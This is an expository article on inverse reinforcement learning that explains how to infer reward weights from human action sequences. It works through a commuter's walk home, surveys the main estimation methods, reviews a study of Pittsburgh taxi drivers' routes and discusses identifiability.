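# Inferring interpretable objectives from human action sequences with inverse reinforcement learning

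## Rewards, sequences of actions and the problem of working backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of their actions. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from a reward, which is a number that scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the analyst starts from behaviour, such as the turns a driver took on the way to work, and looks for a reward that would have made those turns sensible.

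Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate IRL to the study of revealed preference in economics and psychology, which also infers what people want from what they choose. Current work on revealed preference mostly concerns single decisions. IRL deals with sequences of decisions, which are harder to interpret because people often take a step that has little value in itself to reach something they want later.

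### A walk home, and the terms for describing it

A commuter walks home from a station. At point A she can take the street, which gets her home in 10 minutes, or walk 4 minutes to the park gate, B. At B she can go through the park, which takes 10 minutes and gives her one unit of greenery, or around it, which takes 8 minutes and gives her none.

A, B and home are *states*. A state is the model's description of the situation at one step, so if the description leaves out the weather, wet and dry evenings at A are the same state. "Street" and "through" are *actions*. One evening's record (A, towards the park, B, through, home) is an *action trace*, or trajectory. The *transition model*, p(s′ | s, a), is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On this walk every transition probability is 0 or 1, but some would lie in between if one way home involved an unreliable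 bus. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the probability of each action in each state. Together, a policy and a transition model determine the probability of any whole trace, which is the product of the probabilities along it.

The *reward function*, r(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. In principle it could be any table of numbers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used a sum of known quantities, each multiplied by a constant, and this form is still common. The quantities are called *features*, here minutes and greenery, and the constants are called *weights*. Suppose the commuter's weights are −0.5 per minute and +3 per unit of greenery. Their ratio gives a *trade-off rate* of six minutes per unit of greenery, which is the most extra time she will accept for one more unit. Going through the park takes only two minutes longer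 than going around it, so these weights favor the park.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which the model multiplies a reward for each step of delay. At 0 only the present step counts, and at 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. The example uses 1, which is reasonable for a fifteen-minute walk. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. The immediate reward for heading towards the park reflects only the four minutes she loses, but the action value also includes the walk beyond the gate.

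### The inverse problem

The problem is to find the reward function behind a set of traces, given the transition model. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) treated an idealised version, where the analyst knows the person's entire policy, and a more realistic one, where the analyst has only a finite set of traces. Studies of people always face the realistic version. Ng and Russell also showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, so the analyst needs some other basis for choosing among them.

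Researchers call the reward *latent* because nobody observes it; the analyst posits it to account for the choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) write of a reward "presumed to govern" what people do. A weight of +3 on greenery means that the commuter chooses as if a unit of greenery were worth six minutes to her. She might give another reason for walking through the park, such as the ducks, or say that she has never thought about it, and neither answer would refute the weight. The weight also doesn't settle what draws her to the park. If she wants quiet, and the quiet places on her route are also the green ones, an analyst who measured only greenery will attribute the effect to greenery.

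### From a reward to probabilities

To infer a reward from behaviour, the analyst first needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people always take the action with the highest value. This assumption soon fails on real data, because the commuter goes one way on Monday and another on Tuesday from the same state. A model that gives Tuesday's choice a probability of zero cannot explain the record under any weights.

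The usual repair is the *softmax choice rule*, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its action value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in that state. Better actions are more probable and none is impossible. Only differences in value matter, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Computer scientists also know the rule as Boltzmann rationality, and economists as the multinomial logit.

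The value of being in a state then has to allow for the fact that the person will choose by this rule on arriving there. The expression that does so is the *soft value*:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

and the action value uses it for whatever comes next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

When a task has an end, we can solve these equations backwards from it. Home has a value of zero. At B, "through" is worth 10 × (−0.5) + 3 = −2, and "around" is worth 8 × (−0.5) = −4. The difference is 2, so the commuter goes through the park with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88.1%. The soft value of B is log(exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = −1.87. At A, the street is worth −5. The walk to the park gate is worth 4 × (−0.5) = −2, and adding the soft value of B gives −3.87 for heading towards the park. The difference is 1.13, so she heads for the park 75.5% of the time.

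| State | Action | Minutes | Greenery | Reward now | Action value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | through | 10 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 88.1% |
| B | around | 8 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 11.9% |
| A | street | 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 24.5% |
| A | towards the park | 4 | 0 | −2 | −3.87 | 75.5% |

Over many evenings, about 66.5% of her walks go through the park, 24.5% follow the street, and 9.0% go to the gate and then around. Because the outcome of each move is certain, applying the softmax rule directly to the routes' total rewards (−4, −5 and −6) gives the same shares.

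Many authors put a multiplier β, the rationality parameter, in front of Q. At β = 0 choice is completely random, and as β grows without limit the best action becomes certain. The example can set β to 1 without losing generality because β and the weights only appear multiplied together. If both weights doubled, she would go through the park on 98.2% of her visits to B, but a unit of greenery would still be worth six minutes. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent she is, and their ratio reflects how many minutes she would trade for a unit of greenery.

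### What the randomness stands for

The soft value of B is −1.87, slightly better than −2, the value of the best action there. Having a second way home is apparently worth 0.13 to her, even though she seldom takes it. The explanation depends on how one interprets the randomness, and the literature offers three interpretations.

The randomness can be read as error, meaning that the commuter wants the best route but sometimes misses it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this view and treat a demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the softmax rule from a person who settles for "good enough", with an expected reward that falls short of the maximum by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most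 spread-out distribution consistent with what one knows, selects the softmax rule, with a β that falls as ε rises. At B the commuter's expected reward is −2.24 against a possible −2, so ε is 0.24, or about half a minute of walking, which seems a believable amount of carelessness.

The error account doesn't specify whether she allows for her own future mistakes when she plans. Rawat and Rust point out that an early Bayesian method, published by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, applies the softmax rule to action values that assume perfect choices from the next step on. Under that assumption, B is worth exactly −2, and the share heading for the park at A drops from 75.5% to 73.1%. The difference is small here, but it can grow with the number of steps and the number of options at each step.

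**A preference for varied action.** The soft value equals the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly choice is spread across actions. At B the expected reward is −2.24 and the entropy is 0.37, so the soft value is −1.87. We can therefore describe the commuter as an optimiser who gets a small bonus for mixing her routes. The bonus is large when several actions are about equally good and shrinks to zero as one becomes much better than the rest. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a set of axioms from which the softmax policy, the entropy bonus and the equation for the soft value all follow.

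Axioms of this kind support softmax as a design choice for artificial agents, but they give weaker support to a claim about commuters, who may not obey them. Rawat and Rust doubt that people do, because from an economist's standpoint it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, as opposed to what the policy gets them. A taste for variety is plausible on an evening walk, but much less so in a decision to retire. Rawat and Rust also mention a more favourable interpretation, from Matejka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. That model covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would require keeping track of what the person has already learnt.

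**Factors the analyst does not see.** Suppose each action carries an extra reward, ε(a), that the commuter knows and the analyst does not, perhaps because she has a letter to post or sees a friend on the street. (This ε is unrelated to the shortfall above.) She always takes the action with the highest total, but her choices look random to the analyst. She makes no mistakes and has no taste for variety. If the hidden rewards have a bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the softmax rule and the soft value follow exactly. The 0.37 at B is then the average hidden reward of the action she takes.

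This approach assumes that the hidden rewards simply add to the measured ones and are drawn independently at every step. Rain violates the second assumption, since an evening that is wet at A is usually still wet at B. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel distribution and the independence between steps restrictive, and say that computational convenience is a large part of why economists adopt them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists models of this type, called random-utility models, as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality. The two are equivalent when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, but not when it is normally distributed, in which case the simple formulas no longer hold.

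Which account is right hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's walk, but it matters a good deal for deciding what to do about it. On 9.0% of evenings, the commuter goes to the gate and then around the park. That route takes 12 minutes and has no greenery, so the street beats it on the only feature where the two differ. If those evenings are errors, a navigation app would help her by directing her down the street, but if she had a letter to post, it would get in her way. An analyst who has only the traces cannot tell which is the case. The practical remedy is to measure more, because once the model includes the letterbox as a feature, its effect on her route is no longer part of the noise.

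None of the three accounts became popular because it closely matches human data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann rule as the standard model of human decision-making in its field, and Skalse and Abate count it among three standard models in IRL, all of which amount to assuming that people are noisily optimal. They add that human data differ observably from data simulated under these models. The Boltzmann rule is best treated as a workable first approximation, and analysts should look for its errors.

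### Where the problem came from

Several disciplines arrived at the inverse problem separately. Rawat and Rust trace the control-theory version, *inverse optimal control*, to R. E. Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal, meaning that its behaviour minimises some cost function. Around 2010, researchers adapted the approach to biological movement, including how people plan arm motions.

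Economists came to this problem through choice data. In 1973 Daniel McFadden gave them the logit formula for single choices that depend partly on unobserved factors. In 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices, founding the field called *dynamic discrete choice*. Economists' main purpose is still to predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

In computer science, Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it two years later. They had two motives. First, reinforcement learning might describe how humans and animals learn, in which case a scientist would want to know what reward they are learning from. Second, an engineer who wants a machine to do well at a task such as driving needs a reward to train it on, which might be inferred from a skilled person's behaviour.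 The engineer can use any reward that produces good driving, but the scientist needs to find the reward that actually motivates the driver.

In 2009, the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum applied the idea to human observers, modelling how people understand each other's actions as *inverse planning*. Someone who watches a stranger walk to a vending machine infers thirst by asking, in effect, which goal would have produced that path. In later models, the observer can also infer the other person's beliefs, including false ones.

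Although IRL and Rust's models developed separately, Rawat and Rust show that the dominant form of IRL yields the same choice probabilities and the same equation for the soft value as Rust's models with Gumbel noise. Economists attribute the randomness in choices to unseen factors, whereas computer scientists more often attribute it to entropy.

### Why look for a reward at all

A policy already predicts actions, and one can estimate it directly by counting how often the commuter takes each action in each state. This is *behaviour cloning*, and it needs no theory of what she wants, but it can't predict how she will respond when the world changes. Suppose the council locks the park. At B only "around" remains, so B is now worth −4, and heading there from A is worth −6, against −5 for the street. The same two weights predict that the share setting off towards the park will fall from 75.5% to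 26.9%. The cloned policy will go on predicting 75.5% until new data arrive, because it is based only on what she did at A before the change.

Economists use the same reasoning on a larger scale. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence of how people would react to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues, in 2022, estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what would happen under other taxes. Gillingham's team found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A summary of past purchases could not have supported this conclusion. The conclusion does depend on having found the right reward, because rewards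 that fit current behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions of future behaviour.

A reward is also shorter than a policy. In a city with ten thousand junctions, the commuter's policy has an entry for each junction, while her reward may still be two numbers that a reader can understand and dispute. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". An objective can be interpretable only if the reward is succinct, which requires the features to be few and to have meanings a person can recognise.

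Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want, have a further reason to infer rewards from behaviour, which is that people are bad at writing objectives down. Skalse and Abate give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp things safely and a language model that should always be polite. For tasks like these, they argue, it is extremely difficult to write a reward that a machine can never maximise in some unintended way. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding how much weight each goal should get. Most people can list what matters in driving, but few could say how many times worse it is to alarm a pedestrian than to arrive a minute late, although the way they drive reflects some answer. Hand-written rewards tend to leave out such trade-offs. In a 2021 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Remonda and colleagues rewarded racing agents for lap time,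 and the agents matched human speed but controlled the car quite differently.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this idea to define the alignment problem. A human and a robot act together, and the human's reward function determines the payoff of both. The robot doesn't initially know this function, so it has a reason to learn it, and the human's behavior provides evidence. Such behavior is also plentiful. Gleave and Toyer note that car makers can learn from their customers' ordinary driving, whereas asking people to compare pairs of options avoids some of the ambiguity but requires more effort from them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, uses such comparisons and interprets them with the same softmax rule.

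All this assumes that people's actions are a fair guide to their goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that noise around the best choice does not account for all the ways people fall short of it. This is a strong objection because a repeated mistake looks exactly like a preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses one such case, in which people are still learning as they act. It notes that earlier models of human suboptimality assume that the person's policy stays fixed. For example, a commuter who moved to the district last week and has not yet discovered the park will take the street every evening. An analyst who assumes that she knows her options will conclude that she does not care about greenery.

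## Estimating how much each component counts

Suppose an analyst has chosen minutes and greenery as the features of the commuter's walk and now wants their weights. The commuter probably doesn't know them herself, a point Liu, Araujo and colleagues (2013) make about people in general in *Understanding sequential decisions via inverse reinforcement learning*. The analyst does have a long record of the commuter's evening walks, of which 66.5% go through the park, 24.5% follow the street and 9.0% go around the park. The average walk takes 12.84 minutes and includes 0.67 units of greenery. These figures come from weights of −0.5 per minute and +3 per unit of greenery, so a good method should return those weights.

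Researchers proposed four main ways of doing this between 2000 and 2010, and each of the later ones repaired a fault in its predecessors.

### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from a policy they assumed to be optimal and worked out which rewards would make it so. If the reward depends only on the state, every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, so only what follows can separate them. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition. The policy π is optimal if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

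Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of carrying on with π from s′. For a fixed policy these values are linear in the rewards, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because a person who wants nothing has no reason to prefer any action. To rule out such answers, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the person's actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total margin. They capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty for large ones. This makes the search a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

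In the commuter example, the analyst has to pick one policy as the commuter's, and the natural candidate is her favourite route, through the park. It beats the street if a unit of greenery is worth more than four minutes to her, and it beats going around if a unit is worth more than two. All trade-off rates above four minutes therefore fit, and the choice among them depends on the margin. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the margin is largest when both are +1. The analyst would conclude that the commuter enjoys every minute of walking, only because her favourite route is also the longest and a positive weight on walking time increases its margin over the others.

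The method also can't explain why she takes other routes on one-third of her evenings, because no weights can make each of the three routes better than the other two. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is common with margin methods, either because people act imperfectly or because the model leaves out part of what they respond to.

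### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed for behaviour as good as the demonstrator's under the true reward, without trying to identify that reward. They compare policies by their *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature collected under a policy. For the commuter, these are 12.84 minutes and 0.67 units of greenery. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good under every set of weights, including the unknown true one.

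Abbeel and Ng's algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the person's totals exceed those of every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is negligible. They proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds, and showed that the number of traces needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

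They acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover the person's reward. It matches her totals by drawing one policy from its collection at the start of each trace and following it to the end. Each policy is the best one for some set of weights. To match the commuter's averages exactly, the algorithm would have to mix three policies whose weights are incompatible. One of them, used on 9.0% of evenings, goes around the park, a route that is best only for someone who likes long walks and dislikes greenery.

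On a real road network, many mixtures match the same totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical driver who covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and drives in circles on that trip.

### A probability for every reward

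Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that a typical record holds too little information to single out one reward, and that the honest answer is a probability distribution over rewards. The analyst begins with a *prior*, which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour. A choice model gives the probability of the recorded actions under each reward, and Bayes' theorem combines the two into a *posterior*:

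P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The choice model is the softmax rule, which tolerates occasional poor actions. The record also doesn't have to cover every state. The prior can include outside knowledge, for instance that most states are neutral and a few are goals.

Computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so they sampled from it with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that takes a random walk through the space of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward, checks whether the current best policy is still best, and updates the policy if it isn't. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how plausible the new reward is compared with the old one. In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, and the estimate is the average of the visited rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian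 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds this up by walking through action values instead, from which the reward can be computed with simple arithmetic.

Ramachandran and Amir also showed that, when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's margin method gives the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The method thus assumes that most states carry almost no reward. They tested only simulated agents, not people, in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, and the Bayesian average came closer to the true reward than the margin method did.

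The main weakness of their choice model is that it assumes perfect choices after the present one, which affects how it divides probability among routes. If the commuter cared about neither minutes nor greenery, all three routes would be equally good. The model would still give 50% to the street and 25% to each route by the park gate, because it splits the probability once at A and again at B. Ziebart and colleagues use the term *label bias* for this loss of probability from routes with many junctions to routes with few.

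The bias also affects the estimated weights. Fitting this Bayesian choice model to the commuter's shares gives −0.44 per minute and +2.87 per unit of greenery, which makes a unit of greenery worth 6.6 minutes instead of the true 6. These estimates are wrong only because her choices follow the soft value. For a person who plans as though she will never slip, the Bayesian model would be correct, so we need data to choose between the two models.

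### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues returned to feature matching and added a rule for choosing among the many distributions that match. They took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. The reasoning, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is that any less even distribution would favour some routes for reasons the features do not supply. When the outcome of every action is certain, the result is

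P(route) = exp(w · f) / Z

where f holds the route's feature totals, w holds the weights, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, however many junctions they pass, which removes label bias. One set of weights now explains all the routes, so the analyst no longer needs a mixture of different commuters.

This formula can give wrong predictions when chance affects the outcome. Ziebart and colleagues handled chance by multiplying each trace's exponential by the probability of the chance events in it, an approximation they justified by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. Suppose the commuter can take a bus that gets her home in 6 or 18 minutes with equal probability. At −0.5 per minute, the two outcomes are worth −3 and −9, or −6 on average, the same as a sure 12-minute walk. The approximation averages the exponentials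 of the rewards instead, which gives the faster trip most of the weight, as if she could choose the outcome. It therefore values the bus at −3.69, the same as a sure trip of 7.4 minutes, and the model predicts that she would choose the bus over the 12-minute walk 91% of the time.

Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias and credit its removal to a 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. That paper maximises *causal entropy*, which counts the randomness in a person's choices and leaves out the randomness in the world:

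H = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Under this criterion the value of the bus is −6, and she is indifferent between the two. The solution is the softmax rule and the soft value equations used throughout the commuter example.

### Running the algorithm on the commuter's walk

The maximum-entropy algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and improves it by repeating three steps. We can work through the first round by hand, starting with both weights at zero.

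The *backward pass* solves the soft-value equations from the end of the task to its beginning. Home is worth 0. At B both actions are worth 0, so each has a probability of one half, and the soft value of B is log 2, or 0.69. At A taking the street is worth 0 and heading for the park is worth 0.69, so she heads for the park two times in three.

The *forward pass* starts at A and uses those probabilities to calculate how often she takes each action. She takes the street on a third of evenings and goes to B on the other two thirds. At B she chooses each of the two options half the time, so she takes each of the three routes on a third of evenings. The expected totals are 12 minutes and 0.33 units of greenery.

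The *update* compares these totals with the observed ones and moves each weight by the difference, multiplied by a step size:

new weight = old weight + step size × (observed total − expected total)

She averages 12.84 minutes, 0.84 more than the model predicts, so the update raises the weight on time. With a step size of 0.5, that weight goes from 0 to +0.42, although its true value is negative. The weight on greenery rises from 0 to 0.17.

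| Updates | Weight per minute | Weight per unit of greenery | Expected minutes | Expected greenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 13.11 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 12.84 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 12.86 | 0.59 |
| At convergence | −0.50 | 3.00 | 12.84 | 0.67 |

After two updates the model already reproduces her average of 12.84 minutes, but its weight on time is positive, which would mean she likes walking. Only the greenery total is still wrong. As the algorithm raises the weight on greenery to correct it, the model predicts more walks through the park, which are longer, so the weight on time must fall to compensate. The weight on time turns negative after a little over thirty updates, and the weights take several hundred to settle at −0.5 for time and +3 for greenery. Their ratio is the correct trade-off rate of six minutes per unit of greenery.

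Progress is slow because greenery and minutes rise together across her routes. Newton's method adjusts each step for this correlation, so it gets the sign right on its first step, which reaches −0.23 and +2.19. Its second step reaches −0.49 and +2.95.

Averages alone do not reveal preferences, because a person may accept more of something she dislikes to get something she wants. This woman takes longer to get home on average than someone choosing at random, even though she prefers the shorter route when greenery is equal. We can estimate the weight she gives to time by comparing the street with the way around the park, since neither has any greenery. The way around takes two minutes longer, and she chooses it 9.0% of the time against 24.5% for the street. The logarithm of that ratio is −1, so each minute has a weight of −0.5. Going through the park takes another two minutes and adds one unit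 of greenery. She chooses it 66.5% of the time against 9.0% for the way around, a log ratio of 2. The two extra minutes contribute −1, so the unit of greenery must contribute 3, which is its weight.

### The same answer by maximum likelihood

*Maximum likelihood* is the standard statistical principle of choosing the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. It seems to have little to do with entropy, but it leads to the same update. The log probability of one of the commuter's walks is

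log P(route) = w · f − V(A)

because the soft value of the starting point is the logarithm of Z. If a weight rises slightly, the first term grows by the amount of that feature on the route she took. V(A) grows by the amount that the model expects her to collect. The slope of the average log probability is therefore the observed total minus the expected total, which is exactly the quantity in the update. At the top of the hill the slope is zero and the totals match.

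When actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no false peaks, so any method that keeps increasing it will reach the maximum. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with the earlier Bayesian choice model, whose likelihood can have several peaks.

Economists had been maximizing the same likelihood since the 1980s, because Rust's models give the same choice probabilities. His *nested fixed point* algorithm has an outer loop that adjusts the weights and an inner loop that solves for the soft value each time, as the backward pass does. Because of this equivalence, IRL researchers can use econometric tools built around maximum likelihood, including standard errors, and each community can check the other's reward estimates with its own software.

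### Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator

Solving for the soft value after every change in the weights takes little computation on a walk with two decisions. In a model with many states, it accounts for most of the computation, because the usual method takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states. Rawat and Rust explain that Hotz and Miller avoided this in 1993 by recovering the solution from the person's behaviour, since she has already solved her planning problem.

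In the first step, the analyst estimates the policy directly, by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. The commuter goes through the park on 88.1% of her visits to B. In the second step, the analyst uses those frequencies to compute what each action leads to on average. Heading for the park from A leads to 13.76 minutes and 0.88 units of greenery in total, and the street leads to 10 minutes and none. A correction of 0.37 stands for the value of having a choice at B, and it also comes straight from the frequencies. The logit formula then gives one equation for each state. Writing m for the weight on a minute and g for the weight on greenery,

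at B: 2m + g = 2.00

at A: 3.76m + 0.88g + 0.37 = 1.13

where the right-hand sides are the log odds of going through at B and of heading for the park at A. The solution is again m = −0.5 and g = 3. With more states than weights, the equations no longer fit exactly, and the analyst runs an ordinary logit regression on the same quantities. In either case, nobody has to solve the planning problem while searching for the weights.

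This shortcut depends on accurate counts. In two weeks of data, the commuter might have visited B ten times and never gone around. The first step would then estimate the probability of going around as zero, and the equation for B would have no finite solution. Milder versions of the problem occur wherever there are few visits, and Rawat and Rust note that errors in the counts make the weights less precise than those from full maximum likelihood. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the first estimate of the weights to compute a smoother policy, replacing the raw counts with that policy, and repeating. If the process converges, it produces the maximum-likelihood estimate. In 2025, Adusumilli and Eckardt also removed the need for a transition model by estimating what each action leads to directly from the recorded transitions.

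### How certain the weights are

The commuter's shares have been exact so far, but a real record is a sample, so the estimated weights are uncertain. In maximum likelihood, a weight's uncertainty is smaller the faster the probability of the data falls as the weight moves away from its best value. With 100 recorded evenings, the standard errors are 0.19 on the weight of −0.5 per minute and 0.71 on the weight of +3 for greenery. The weight on time is less certain relative to its size because it depends entirely on the 33 or so evenings when she stays out of the park.

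Readers usually want the trade-off rate, but its uncertainty cannot be calculated from those two numbers alone. Samples that exaggerate her dislike of walking also exaggerate her liking for greenery, because she accepts the long route just as often. The two errors have a correlation of −0.95 and largely cancel in the ratio. The estimated trade-off rate is 6 minutes with a standard error of 1.1, whereas treating the errors as independent would give a standard error of 2.7. Studies that report weights should therefore also report either the correlations or the trade-off rates with their own intervals.

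Ratios become unstable when the denominator could be zero. With only 25 evenings, the 95% interval for the weight on time runs from about −1.3 to +0.3, which includes zero, so the trade-off rate could be anything, including negative. A Bayesian analysis handles this better because the analyst computes the ratio for every sampled pair of weights and reports a range that contains, for example, 95% of the ratios. If that range is very wide, it fairly describes the evidence.

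Many studies also penalise large weights. One reason, which Ziebart and colleagues explain, is that the observed totals are themselves estimates, and requiring the model to match them only to within their likely error is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights. The penalty keeps a rare feature from getting a very large weight based on two or three trips. It also pulls every weight towards zero, some more than others, which can distort the trade-off rates.

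None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the model, such as a missing feature. They also assume independent observations, but trips by the same person resemble one another. When a few people supply thousands of trips, an analyst who wants to generalise to other people should base the error on the number of people rather than the number of trips.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy method on 12 weeks of GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. They modeled the road network around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move from a segment to the next. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded the shortest, noisiest and most circular. They then trained on 20% of the remaining trips and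 tested on the other 80%, a total of 7,403 test trips.

They described each route by 22 features: the miles it covered on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard right. They assumed that each driver knew his destination and that all the drivers shared one set of weights. To save computing time, they compared each driven route with a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than with every possible one. Distance and turns have no common unit, so the researchers expressed each weight as a trade-off against time, in seconds, by assuming that interstate traffic moves at 65 miles an hour. Each extra road segment, for example, counted as much as 1.4 seconds of driving, on top of the effects of its length and type.

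The researchers compared the model with a prediction that drivers take the fastest route, with a later margin method by Ratliff and colleagues, and with the action-based choice model that Ramachandran and Amir had used. For the action-based model, they tested both its most probable route and the route with the lowest cost under its weights.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Routes matched over at least 90% of their distance | Average log probability |
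|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

In the original paper, the predicted route overlapped the driven route by 78.79% on average. This does not support Rawat and Rust's statement that the model correctly predicted "nearly 80% of paths", because a prediction can overlap a good deal while going wrong in the middle. Even if matching at least 90% of a route's distance counts as a correct prediction, the model predicted only 52.98% of routes.

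The differences between models are statistically significant but uneven in size. Models that learn weights do considerably better than one that assumes drivers minimise time, whereas the choice between the two probabilistic models changes the overlap by only one to one and a half percentage points. Their log probabilities differ more, by 1.06, which means that the maximum-entropy model made the driven route nearly three times as probable, on a geometric average. This is the best evidence here on the dispute over label bias, and it favours a model in which whole routes compete. However, the paper describes this last measure as covering the training trips in the text but the withheld trips in the table's caption.

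In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues modelled the same drivers with more features, including accidents, congestion, road closures and the time of day, and a separate weight for every road segment. The overlap rose to 82.6% and the share of routes matched to 61.0%. The fastest-route prediction scored almost the same as before, at 72.5% and 44.0%, so the test trips were probably no easier. But the researchers also trained on 80% of the trips, four times as many as before, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new features and how much from the extra data. Predictions of 55,725 individual decisions at junctions allow a cleaner comparison. The model got 91.0% right without the traffic and time information, and 93.2% with it.

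A single set of weights for 25 drivers may also fail to describe any of them. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city how they felt about various driving situations. Nine disliked exploring unfamiliar areas, eight liked it and four did not mind. A model fitted to all of them could easily give unfamiliar roads a weight near zero, which a reader would take for indifference.

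## What choices can and cannot determine about a reward

A longer record of the commuter's walks would shrink the standard errors on her weights, but even an unlimited record would leave some doubt about her reward. *Identification* is the question of whether unlimited data on a person's behaviour would determine a unique reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that in general it would not, even if the analyst knew the policy and the transition probabilities exactly.

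Their result is generous to the analyst, who also knows how the person plans. In the commuter's case, this means that she follows the softmax rule, values the future by the soft value and is right about where each action leads. (If the analyst has to infer the planner as well, many more rewards fit.)

### From probabilities to action values

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

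so choices reveal differences between action values and nothing else about them. At B the log odds of going through the park are 2. Action values of −2 and −4 fit this, and so do 10 and 8.

The value of heading for the park from A includes the soft value of B, whose level is unknown. The analyst therefore knows only that the reward for the first leg plus the value of B exceeds the street's reward by 1.13. The first leg could be unpleasant and the gate valuable, or the reverse. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

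They also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The difference is n, one for each state. The commuter's walk has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so the analyst lacks one number for A and one for B.

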